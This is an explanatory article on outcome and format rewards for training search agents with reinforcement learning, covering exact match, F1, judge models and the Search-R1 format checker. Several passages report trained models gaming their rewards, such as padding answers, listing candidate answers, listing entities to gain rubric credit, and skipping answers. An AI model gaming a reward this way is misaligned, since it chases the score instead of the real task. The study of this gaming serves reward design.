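# Outcome and format rewards in reinforcement learning for search agents, and how format rewards change model behaviour

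## How a search agent is trained with reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by reasoning in text, sending queries to a search engine, and reading the passages that come back. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents once and the model writes one answer from them. A search agent decides when to search, what to search for, and when to stop.

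The first search agents relied on hand-written prompts or on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples of good searching. These examples take a lot of work to produce because people have to write or check every step. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers and a rule that scores each attempt, not examples of good queries. The model tries a question, the rule scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

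*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) describes a version of this training that several later studies use as their baseline. The researchers applied it to models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. They trained both base models, which have only been pretrained, and instruct models, which have also been trained to follow instructions.

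### One question through the loop

Search-R1 depends on a fixed layout of tags, short labels in angle brackets that open and close a stretch of text. The prompt contains the question and a few rules. The model must reason inside think tags whenever it receives new information. To look something up, it writes a query inside search tags, and the results appear inside information tags. It may search any number of times, and it puts the final answer inside answer tags without a detailed explanation. Jin and colleagues deliberately limited the prompt to layout, leaving out any search strategy or instruction for the model to check its work, so that they could observe which habits training produced.

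One sample question in the Search-R1 paper asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model first wrote in its think tags that it had to find the singer's birthplace, then wrote the query "Curious fragrance information". When the model writes the closing search tag, the program that runs the loop stops it and sends the query to a retriever, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The program inserts the top three passages into the transcript between information tags, and the model continues from there.

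The passages named Britney Spears. A second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", returned a text that says she was born in McComb, Mississippi. This was enough to answer the question, but the model also searched for the location of McComb before it wrote the correct answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification. The transcript also supports the reading that the model had not recognized that it had the answer, because it writes in one sentence that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and that it needs to find out which city and state that is.

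The loop ends when the model closes an answer tag or runs out of actions, which Search-R1 limits to four. If the model stops without completing a query or an answer, that also counts as an action, and the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the transcript. Because this text is in the first person, it looks like a continuation of the model's own reasoning. The printed algorithm ends after the fourth action, but two of the paper's sample transcripts contain four searches followed by an answer, so the actual code apparently allows one more turn.

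The complete transcript, with the model's text and the inserted passages, is one rollout.

### From one score to an update

When the rollout is over, a rule compares the text inside the answer tags with the reference answer. Search-R1 gives 1 if the two strings match exactly and 0 if they do not. This is an outcome reward: it depends only on the final answer, and no step on the way there earns anything. Training then pursues the following objective:

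maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R) )

Here x is a question, y is a rollout, r is its score, and E is the average over many questions and rollouts. R is the search engine, whose results form part of y. The policy, π, is the model being trained, which gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

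This KL penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a second neural network supplies the score. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) calls the penalty crucial in that setting, because a model trained to maximise such a score without it begins to write less coherent text. Many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where a simple rule can check the answer, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Search-R1 keeps it at a low weight (β = 0.001).

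To update the model, the algorithm computes, for each token in the rollout, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. It then multiplies this direction by a number that reflects how well the rollout went. The update makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The algorithms use the advantage for that number, which is the score minus the expected score, because the raw score would treat success on an easy question the same as success on a hard one. If a model gets a question right one time in five, its expected score is 0.2, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.2. If it gets the question right four times in five, a right answer has an advantage of only 0.2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.8.

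The three common algorithms differ mainly in where the expected score comes from.

**PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict a rollout's score from the text so far. These predictions give each token its own advantage, but the critic is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn from a single score at the end of each rollout. PPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this limit, called clipping, to prevent excessively large steps.

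**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but doesn't use a critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question, five in Search-R1, and uses their average score as the expected score. A rollout's advantage is its score minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / std. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

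**REINFORCE**, which dates from 1992, is the simplest of the three algorithms. Ahmadian and colleagues' version treats the whole output as one action and uses the average of all rewards so far in training as the expected score. Some implementations don't subtract an expected score from the reward. For example, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which replicates Search-R1 and compares all three algorithms on it, describes its version as using the direct return without an external baseline.

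When the final answer is right, GRPO and this whole-output form of REINFORCE credit all of the model's text before it. The third search in the fragrance example contributed nothing to the answer, yet it would receive the same credit as the second.

In search training, a rollout includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. An ordinary update would make the model more or less likely to produce those passages, so Jin and colleagues mask them. Each token is marked 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from the search engine, and the update is computed only on tokens marked 1. The retrieved tokens remain in the model's context. The mask also applies to the KL penalty in GRPO.

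Jin and colleagues tested the mask by using PPO to train base models with and without it. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven test sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the mask helped on every set. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, averaging 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it, and did slightly worse with the mask on the two sets where its scores were lowest. Later work has kept the mask; *CriticSearch* (2025), for example, trains only on the model's reasoning, queries and answers.

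### The questions

Jin and colleagues trained on a mixture of two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and tested on those two and five others. Researchers sort the seven by the number of "hops", the separate facts that an answer has to connect. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA are single-hop sets, for which one good search usually suffices. The other four are multi-hop, and they are the ones that call for several searches:

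- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, designed them to require more than one document, and included questions that compare two things.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, which take two to four hops by the count of *Locate Then Ask* (2022).
- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built them by chaining simple questions so that one step depends on the answer to another. *ConRAG* (2026) gives an example: what currency is used where Billy Giles died?
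- Bamboogle has only 125 questions, all two-hop and written by people. A direct Google search does not answer them, as *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) notes.

A search agent does not always search twice when a question needs two searches. Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with each algorithm, using an exact-match reward and a prompt without think tags, and then counted the searches each model made.

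| Test set | Hops | Searches per question, PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1 | 1.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 1.96 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| PopQA | 1 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 1.99 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2–4 | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.56 |
| MuSiQue | 2–4 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Bamboogle | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.70 |

The larger models trained with GRPO and REINFORCE searched more on questions that needed more searches, while the larger model trained with PPO searched about twice regardless of the question. The 3-billion-parameter models searched exactly once per question on every dataset, under all three algorithms. The number of searches therefore depends on the training algorithm and model size as well as the question's difficulty.

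Results are usually summarized as the average over the seven sets. This average gives each set equal weight, so Bamboogle's 125 questions count for as much as the 12,576 in the 2WikiMultihopQA test set. One more right answer on Bamboogle raises the average by about 0.001. A handful of Bamboogle questions can therefore account for a small difference between averages.

### Where the format reward came from

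The practice of paying a model for its layout entered this field from outside search. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which showed that reinforcement learning on checkable problems in mathematics, coding and logic could teach a base model to reason at length. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no search engine. Its reward had two parts, added together with equal weight:

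reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward checked the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a program against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning inside think tags. DeepSeek's stated purpose for the tags was to mark off the reasoning so that people could interpret and analyse it, not to get more answers right. The accuracy reward also depended on format, because it could check a mathematical answer only if the answer appeared in a specified form, such as inside a box.

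Search-R1 adopted the think and answer tags and the reliance on simple rules, but left out the format reward. Jin and colleagues explained that the trained model already showed "strong structural adherence", and left more complex format rewards to future work. That describes the model at the end of training, and it may have behaved quite differently at the start. The paper used only instruct models for the comparison methods that involved no training, on the grounds that base models fail to follow instructions. A base model in Search-R1 must therefore have learned the format during training, guided only by the score for its final answer.

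Two months later, in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers added a format reward to Search-R1 and measured its effect on accuracy. Their motive differed from DeepSeek's because a search agent needs the tags to run a search. A query without proper search tags never reaches the search engine, and the model then has to answer without the information it was looking for.

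A format reward may not be necessary, because the outcome reward already favours the right format indirectly. A badly formatted query fails and wastes an action, and an answer that the program cannot extract scores zero. A format reward favours the right format directly, and the model can receive it even when its answer is wrong. What does this extra reward improve, and what does it change in the model's behaviour besides the format?

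## Scoring the final answer

The outcome reward comes from a short program that finds the final answer in a rollout, cleans it up, and compares it with the reference answer.

The program first extracts the text between the answer tags. If a rollout contains several pairs of tags, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) uses the last. The program then normalises the answer and the reference so that trivial differences don't count. The usual rules come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. Its scoring program, *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, puts the text in lower case and deletes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces.

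For the comparison itself, most developers use either exact match or F1. Exact match (EM), as *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines it, is all or nothing:

EM(a, A) = 1 if norm(a) = norm(a*) for at least one a* in A, and 0 otherwise

Here a is the model's answer, A is the set of accepted reference answers, and norm is the normalisation. Some questions have more than one accepted answer. For example, Henry VIII's birthplace can be given as Greenwich Palace or the Palace of Placentia, which are two names for the same building.

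F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

If there are several reference answers, the highest score counts. Suppose the only reference answer to the earlier question about the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance Curious is "McComb, Mississippi".

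| Model's answer | After normalisation | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi. | mccomb mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| The city of McComb, Mississippi | city of mccomb mississippi | 0 | 0.67 |
| McComb, MS | mccomb ms | 0 | 0.50 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | jackson mississippi | 0 | 0.50 |
| Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | britney spears was born in mccomb mississippi | 0 | 0.44 |

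Exact match rejects three correct answers here. F1 gives all three some credit, but it scores an answer with the wrong city higher than a full-sentence answer with the right one.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang et al., 2025) compared F1 with a language model's judgment on 1,176 answers and found that F1 sometimes gave credit to wrong answers and none to correct ones. A composer's birth date that was off by a day scored 0.67, while "Second" scored zero where the reference was "2", as did "Trojans" where the reference was "the Trojan side". The paper also lists "56,000" against "56000" as a zero, although the SQuAD script would delete the comma and treat the two as equal, so the score can depend on details of the normalisation code.

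F1 includes precision because a model can easily exploit recall alone. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a search agent trained on a recall reward learned to fill its answers with irrelevant information. A penalty for long answers made them much shorter, but the agent then listed several candidate answers within the length limit.

F1 penalises padding, but listing candidates can still raise the expected score when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two one-word answers. If it names one, its expected F1 is 0.5. If it names both, its F1 is 0.67. Under exact match, naming one also scores 0.5 on average, but naming both scores 0.

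*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the opposite problem. It switched from exact match to F1 because its model wrote very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. Exact match as defined above would never reward this, so its check may have accepted any answer containing a reference string.

### The format demand inside the outcome reward

An outcome reward already encourages the right format indirectly, because even a correct answer scores zero if the program cannot extract it. The training loop can enforce format much more strictly. In Wan and colleagues' system, each turn must consist of a block of reasoning followed by either a tool call or an answer. Anything else, even one malformed query, ends the rollout immediately with a reward of zero. Search-R1 is less strict and lets the model try again after an invalid action.

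This indirect pressure to format answers properly works only when the model has a chance of being right. Under exact match, a wrong answer in perfect tags scores zero, the same as a rollout with no tags, so a model that rarely finds the right answer gets little information about which of its rollouts were properly formatted.

### When models stop answering

Xu and colleagues compared exact match and F1 by training the same models with each reward, using PPO and a prompt without think tags. In the first 250 training steps, while both runs were stable, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers had a mean length of 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match. F1 gives partial credit to correct answers with extra words, which would explain the difference, but the difference is less than half a word or token.

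Xu and colleagues got better final results by training on exact match than on F1. The model trained on F1 averaged 0.391 exact match over the seven test sets, against 0.422 for the model trained on exact match. It even scored lower on F1 (0.471 against 0.496). The order was the same for the 3-billion-parameter models, but the gaps were much smaller.

Xu and colleagues traced the problem to sudden drops in score during F1 training. In these drops, the model answered a much smaller share of the questions, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed about the same. They call this answer avoidance. Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so the model learns to give no answer instead of doing complex reasoning.

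Answering is still better than giving no answer, even when wrong and missing answers score the same. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, answering scores 0.4 on average under exact match, and giving no answer scores 0. With an expected score of 0.4, a right answer has an advantage of 0.6, while a wrong answer and a missing answer each have an advantage of −0.4. Training discourages both failures equally, but the model can only succeed by answering. Giving no answer could score better on average only if a wrong answer scored less than a missing one. The reward also has no penalty for effort, so the model gains nothing by reasoning less.

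The explanation also doesn't show why the F1 run was less stable than the exact-match run. Exact match gives zero to both wrong and missing answers too. F1 should discourage missing answers more than exact match does, because many wrong answers earn partial credit.

When a model has no chance of answering a question correctly, all its rollouts score zero whether it answers or not, so the reward doesn't correct a habit of not answering. If some other instability produces that habit, it can persist on those questions. Scoring wrong and missing answers equally would then help explain why the model recovers slowly, but not why it stopped answering.

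One of Xu and colleagues' transcripts looks more like a loss of control over the format than a decision to stay silent. It comes from a different run, which used exact match and a prompt with think tags and collapsed as those tags multiplied. The question asked when the first Curious George book came out. The model searched, found a passage that gave 1941, and wrote "1941" inside think tags over and over without ever opening an answer tag. It had a candidate answer but did not submit it. (The reference answer was 1939, so submitting it would have scored zero anyway.)

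Jayadas and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the rewards in a much smaller model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with GRPO, using three random seeds for each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and a version of F1 that gives 0.1 to a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the reference. Exact match came last on every seed when they compared the best checkpoints from the first 180 steps.

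Missing answers were also most common under exact match. On the multi-hop test sets, 22.8% of rollouts ended without an answer after exact-match training, 12.7% after F1 training, and 5.0% after training with F1 and the 0.1 floor. Almost all of these rollouts reached the 8,192-token limit. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate of the three, but they also left the most questions unfinished, and those may have been the harder ones.

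Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match gave the small model too little to learn from. If all five rollouts for a question are wrong, exact match gives them all zero and GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. F1 can still rank them by how close they came to the correct answer. They did not record how often all five rollouts were wrong, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The ranking of the rewards is also tentative, because they chose the best checkpoints using the same test questions they report results on, and one exact-match run recovered strongly with longer training.

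The two studies differ in model, algorithm, training questions and prompt, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results. The small model trained on plain F1 did not collapse, even though it had no protection against answer avoidance. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the trigger for the collapse is still unknown.

#### Penalties for not searching and not answering

Xu and colleagues' repair was to subtract a small amount when the model skips a step:

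reward = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A rollout that searches but gives no answer now scores −0.1, while one that searches and answers wrongly scores at least 0. The share of rollouts that gave an answer no longer dropped, and average exact match rose to 0.429.

| Training reward | Xu and colleagues, 7B | Xu and colleagues, 3B | Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B |
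|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.297 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.305 |
| F1 with the two penalties | 0.429 | 0.321 | – |
| F1 with a floor of 0.1 for valid format | – | – | 0.307 |

*Average exact match over seven test sets. The 0.8B figures are means over three seeds, within the first 180 training steps.*

The penalties clearly helped F1 training, but the larger model scored only 0.007 higher with F1 and penalties than with plain exact match, and Xu and colleagues' tables don't include the spread across repeated runs. They also added both penalties at once and only to F1, so their results don't show which penalty mattered or whether exact match with the same penalties would have done even better.

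The no-answer penalty works much like a format reward, since it depends on whether the model submits an answer and not on what the answer says. It also encourages the model to guess when it has found nothing, because "I don't know" usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The no-search penalty applies even to correct answers, so a model that answers correctly from memory gets 0.9 instead of 1.

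### Right answers without the evidence

Comparing strings cannot show whether a model found an answer by searching or recalled it from memory. In a May 2025 study of rewards and search engines, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a search engine that returned random passages. The model quickly learned to avoid searching, but it still averaged 0.241 exact match over the seven test sets, compared with 0.430 for a model trained and tested with a good search engine. More than half of the higher score was therefore available from memory.

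In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects training. They found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later systems search lacked 295,331 of the documents that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue list as supporting evidence. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 had evidence missing.

GRPO makes no update when every rollout in a group gets the same score, so these questions would do little harm if the model always failed them. But a model trained with Search-R1's exact-match reward answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. For 831 of these, every rollout was right, so again there was no update. The other 866 groups contained both right and wrong answers, and the update favoured whatever the model had done in the successful rollouts. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of these successes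 were guesses from memory. If so, training reinforced queries that had not found the answer. The model may also have really found some of the answers, because a different article can contain the same fact.

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained Qwen3-8B with four methods, including Search-R1's. Training on the completed collection raised average exact match by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four methods. When they left the questions affected by the missing documents out of training, scores differed by only about 0.2 to 1 point between the two collections, and neither collection was consistently better.

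This control shows that the affected questions caused the gap, but they could have done so in two ways. The incomplete collection may have taught the model bad habits by rewarding guesses. It also meant that the model could learn little about searching from more than a third of the training questions, which the completed collection made useful again. Removing these questions from both sides eliminates both effects, so the 2 to 6 points cannot be attributed to rewarded guesses alone.

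### Judge models and long answers

A developer can avoid the errors of word matching by giving another language model the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and asking whether the agent's answer is correct. Wan and colleagues did this with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, while training a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches the live web. The agent performed substantially better than one trained on F1.

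Part of this advantage may come from the test, because Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model closely related to the training judge, graded the final answers. Training on one judge's scores should raise the scores given by a similar judge. The two judges agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements by hand and found that the cheaper judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger judge in 13. They also checked 100 of the stronger judge's decisions, which closely matched their own. Judging short answers against a known reference seems to be easy even for a cheap model.

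In MaskSearch, a judge-based reward also stopped the padding and listing, and it outperformed the recall reward by 34.71 points and the length-penalised version by 19.48.

Long answers are harder to score because there may be no single text to compare them with. Jin and colleagues examined whether F1 would still work as a reward. They trained models on ASQA, whose questions need long factual answers, and tested them on ASQA and on ELI5, whose questions need open-ended explanations. The search agents received a format reward as well as F1. For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained models on the same questions with reinforcement learning but no search engine.

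| F1 score | ASQA, 3B | ASQA, 7B | ASQA, 14B | ELI5, 3B | ELI5, 7B | ELI5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.424 | 0.437 | 0.444 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Search agent, PPO | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.260 |
| Search agent, GRPO | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.272 | 0.275 | 0.273 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that rule-based rewards remain effective for long answers. The ASQA results partly support this, since searching helped in five of the six comparisons. On ELI5, however, none of the search agents beat the model without search. Even on ASQA, much of the improvement did not come from searching, since training without search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.303 to 0.437.

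F1 may also not capture what searching contributes to a long answer. It measures how many words the answer shares with a reference, so a model can improve its score by learning the typical length and vocabulary of the references. F1 barely penalizes some serious errors. If a model reproduces a 50-word reference exactly but inserts the word "not", the answer still gets an F1 of 0.99, while an excellent explanation in different words could score far lower.

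Some newer systems use rubrics, which are lists of specific points that a judge model checks one at a time. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), from Tsinghua University's THUDM group, breaks a multi-hop question into small factual statements. A rollout gets credit for a statement only if it names the entities involved, cites a web page that supports the statement, and connects the statement to the final answer. A lucky guess therefore earns less than a correct answer backed by evidence. THUDM used a DeepSeek model as the judge in training and a GPT-5 model in evaluation, so habits that raise scores only with the training judge should help less in evaluation.

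The rubric credit goes only to rollouts with the correct final answer. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long collections of documents, tests removing this condition. When wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, the average score over its benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 57.1. During training, the model answered correctly less often and met less of the rubric, but its total reward was higher because every rollout could earn some credit. The model had started to list entities from the documents that resembled the expected ones.

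THUDM reports that its agents also do well on open-ended research tasks, but it trained them on questions with definite answers. A research report usually has no single correct answer on which rubric credit could depend. Wan and colleagues list open-ended questions as a limitation of their work, because nobody can write down every valid answer in advance and the reward has to reflect finer differences in quality. A rubric for reports therefore has to credit each point separately, which leaves it open to the listing that *LongTraceRL* observed and to any mistakes the judge makes consistently.

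## Checking the format

Every reward in the last section needs a final answer that a program can find in the rollout. Researchers use the word "format" for this property and for two others:

- An executable search call: the program that runs the loop can find a query in the model's text and send it to the search engine.
- A parseable answer: the scoring program can find the final answer, usually between answer tags.
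- A valid rollout: the whole transcript has every required tag, closed and in an allowed order.

A search agent needs executable calls and parseable answers to work, but the prescribed order is an extra rule set by the developer. Search-R1's program responds to search and answer tags whether or not the model reasoned first, so a rollout can search successfully and answer correctly while breaking the format rules.

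Jin and colleagues added their format reward in May 2025 so that the model would produce executable calls, but their published checker tests whether the whole rollout is valid, which is a much stricter condition.

### The published checker

The checker is a short Python function that returns true or false with an error message. It first looks for the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the Qwen chat format and ignores everything before it. This excludes the prompt, which contains its own tags. A rollout without the marker fails immediately, so a model with another chat format needs a modified checker.

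The function then counts the opening and closing tags of each kind (think, search, information and answer). If the two counts differ for any kind, the rollout fails.

Finally, the function splits the text at every tag and goes through the pieces in order. It works as a state machine, a program that stores only its current stage and has a fixed list of what may come next.

| State | Text allowed | Next tag allowed | New state |
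|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | open think | Thinking |
| Thinking | any | close think | Thought finished |
| Thought finished | none | open search *or* open answer | Searching *or* Answering |
| Searching | any | close search | Query finished |
| Query finished | none | open information | Results |
| Results | any | close information | Results finished |
| Results finished | none | open think | Thinking |
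| Answering | any | close answer | End |
| End | none | none | – |

*The states of the checker, with simplified names. Spaces and line breaks may appear anywhere.*

Any other tag, or any text in a state that allows none, makes the rollout fail at that point. A rollout passes if it is in the End state when the pieces run out. The valid rollouts are therefore exactly those with this pattern:

(think, search, information) repeated n times, then think, answer

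A rollout can answer without searching and still be valid, because n can be zero. It is invalid if it runs out of actions before answering.

The counting step is redundant and only changes the error message. The state machine alone would catch any mismatch, because every path to the End state closes each tag before it opens the next.

### Four rollouts

Suppose that the model, asked again for the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance Curious, already knows that the singer is Britney Spears and needs only one search. A valid rollout goes as follows:

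1. The model writes inside think tags that it needs her birthplace. The checker moves from Start to Thought finished.
2. The model writes "Britney Spears birthplace" inside search tags, which leads to Query finished.
3. The program inserts the retrieved passages inside information tags, which leads to Results finished.
4. The model notes inside think tags that a passage names McComb. The checker is back at Thought finished.
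5. The model writes "McComb, Mississippi" inside answer tags, and the checker reaches End.

Three variations on this rollout also search successfully and give the correct answer, but the checker rejects them all.

**An unclosed tag.** The model does not close its second think block and goes straight to the answer. There are two opening think tags but only one closing tag, so the rollout fails the tag count before the state machine starts. The scoring program can still extract the answer, which gets the full outcome reward. An unclosed search tag would have done more damage, because the search would not have run.

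If the model searches without thinking first, the rollout fails the format check, even if the search returns useful passages. The tags balance, so the rollout passes the count, but its first tag is an opening search tag and the Start state allows only an opening think tag. A rollout in which the model reads its results and immediately sends another query fails in the same way, at the second query.

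A rollout can fail the format check even when the model corrects its mistake. In this example, the model finishes its first think block and stops without writing a query or an answer. The program adds a corrective message, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The model then writes the query, reads the passages, thinks, and answers. Without the message, the sequence of tags would be identical to that of the valid rollout. The rollout fails because the program put the message between the closing think tag and the opening search tag, where the checker allows no text.

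The rollout could still have passed if the model had stopped just before closing the think block. The message would then have landed inside the block, where any text is allowed.

This loophole depends on the wording of the message. Su (2026), in *Search-R1, Re-examined*, retrained Search-R1 in many variations and printed parts of the training logs. The message in these logs is longer and includes the literal search tags, with an instruction to put the query between them. With that wording, any rollout that triggers a correction fails the format check, because the checker allows no search tag inside a block and no text outside one. The model therefore loses the format part of its score after one such mistake, however well it recovers.

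### What the checker ignores and what it requires

The checker places no conditions on what the model writes inside the tags. The query can be nonsense, and the thinking can be unrelated to the question or the answer. The blocks can also be empty, because the function skips pieces that contain only spaces. The shortest valid rollout is an empty think block followed by an empty answer block.

Testing whether the thinking supports the answer requires a different measurement. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses Search-R1's four tags to divide a rollout into steps, then evaluates how faithful the reasoning in those steps is. *Plan Before Search* (2026) trains an agent to write a plan before it searches. It adds a simpler test of content by scoring how many words each step of the plan shares with the thinking that follows it. Copying words from the plan would also raise this score.

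The tag order provides one safeguard. The checker accepts an information block only directly after a query, where the program stops the model and inserts the real search results. A model that writes its own "search results" inside information tags therefore always fails the check, though it can still invent facts in its thinking.

The required order also assumes that an agent should think before every search and before the answer, but the check doesn't test whether that thinking improves the answers. If the check were applied to a template without think tags, such as the one Xu and colleagues used in their reward comparisons, every rollout that searches would fail at its first search tag. Good and bad layouts would then get the same format score, so the model could learn nothing from it.

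Other developers require different layouts. The checker in *HiPRAG* (2025), a method for reducing unnecessary searches, requires exactly one think block, containing only smaller step blocks, followed by exactly one answer, which must not be empty. The valid rollout above would fail because it has two think blocks. *Plan Before Search* requires plan and refine tags as well, and a think block immediately before each search. Rates of "correct format" are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies used the same checker.

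Some developers give partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, adds up four separate checks:

format score = 0.5 × [report in answer tags] + 0.2 × [citations] + 0.2 × [reasoning] + 0.1 × [valid tool call]

Each bracket is 1 if the rollout contains the item and 0 if it does not. A report in proper tags with some reasoning scores 0.7 even if the agent never searched and cited nothing. Partial credit can score a nearly correct layout above a very wrong one, which helps a model that rarely gets everything right. But these four checks only test whether each item is present, so putting the items in the wrong order does not lower the score.

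*SCOPE* (2026) gives a format score to the output of a model that searches for material and then writes a task for another model to solve. The score averages three parts: the share of the model's turns that contain a think block, the number of valid searches relative to an expected number, and whether the last turn contains a properly structured task. The second part partly rewards how much the model searches, because a model that writes perfect tags but searches less than expected loses credit.

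### Errors in the checks

Retrieved pages can cause false rejections, just as the corrective message can. Jin and colleagues' checker examines everything after the assistant marker, including the passages from the search engine. If a passage contains one of the tags, the checker treats that tag as part of the layout. For example, an agent that searches the web might retrieve the Search-R1 paper, which prints its prompt with the think tags included. An opening think tag would then appear within the search results, where the checker allows only a closing information tag, and the rollout would fail no matter how well the model used the page.

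Such pages should be very rare in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the problem matters more for agents that read the live web. The model can also cause a rejection by mentioning a tag in its thinking, for instance when it writes that it should use a search tag next.

Rejections caused by inserted text are easy to prevent. The checker could use the token mask from the update to skip any text the model did not write. *SCOPE* divides the rollout into turns and looks for think and search tags only in the model's turns.

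How much a false rejection lowers the reward depends on how the developer combines the format check with the outcome reward. In Jin and colleagues' main experiments, it took 0.2 or 0.4 of a point off a correct answer. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) multiplies the answer's F1 by a format score of 0 or 1, so a false rejection reduces the reward for a perfect answer to zero.

Answer extraction can also go wrong. In one of Su's log entries, a model whose training had collapsed wrote nothing but exclamation marks, yet the extracted answer in the log is "and". Su attributes this to answer tags in the model's output, but the corrective message is a likelier source. It includes an instruction to put the query between an opening search tag and a closing one. If the message has the same instruction for answers, the only word between those answer tags is "and", and the extractor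 would have taken that word for the model's answer.

This error doesn't change an exact-match reward. However, it would not trigger a penalty for missing answers, such as Xu and colleagues', because the program would record an answer. Anyone reading the logs would also count a broken rollout as a wrong answer.

Extraction errors can also distort the measured results. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, an exploratory study of a very small model on school mathematics, points out that most open GRPO code uses the same function to extract answers, compute rewards and measure test performance. If a model knows an answer but puts it in the wrong tags, the function counts it as wrong. Training that teaches the model only to use the right tags therefore raises measured accuracy. A base model that starts with poor formatting has the most to gain this way.

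### Tags and native tool calls

Search-R1's tags are a format that its developers made up and explained in the prompt. Many instruct models have already learned another way to call a tool. In function calling, which *Notation Matters* (2026) traces to an interface that OpenAI introduced in 2023, the developer describes each tool to the model by its name, its purpose and the types of input it takes. The model responds with a structured call in JSON, a standard text notation for data. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) considers this the dominant interface in deployed agents. A typical prompt, printed in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), asks for an object with the function's name and arguments inside tool-call tags:

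`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Britney Spears birthplace"}}`

JSON is harder to write than a pair of tags. A missing brace or quotation mark can make the whole call unreadable. Quotation marks inside a query each need a backslash in JSON, but not between search tags.

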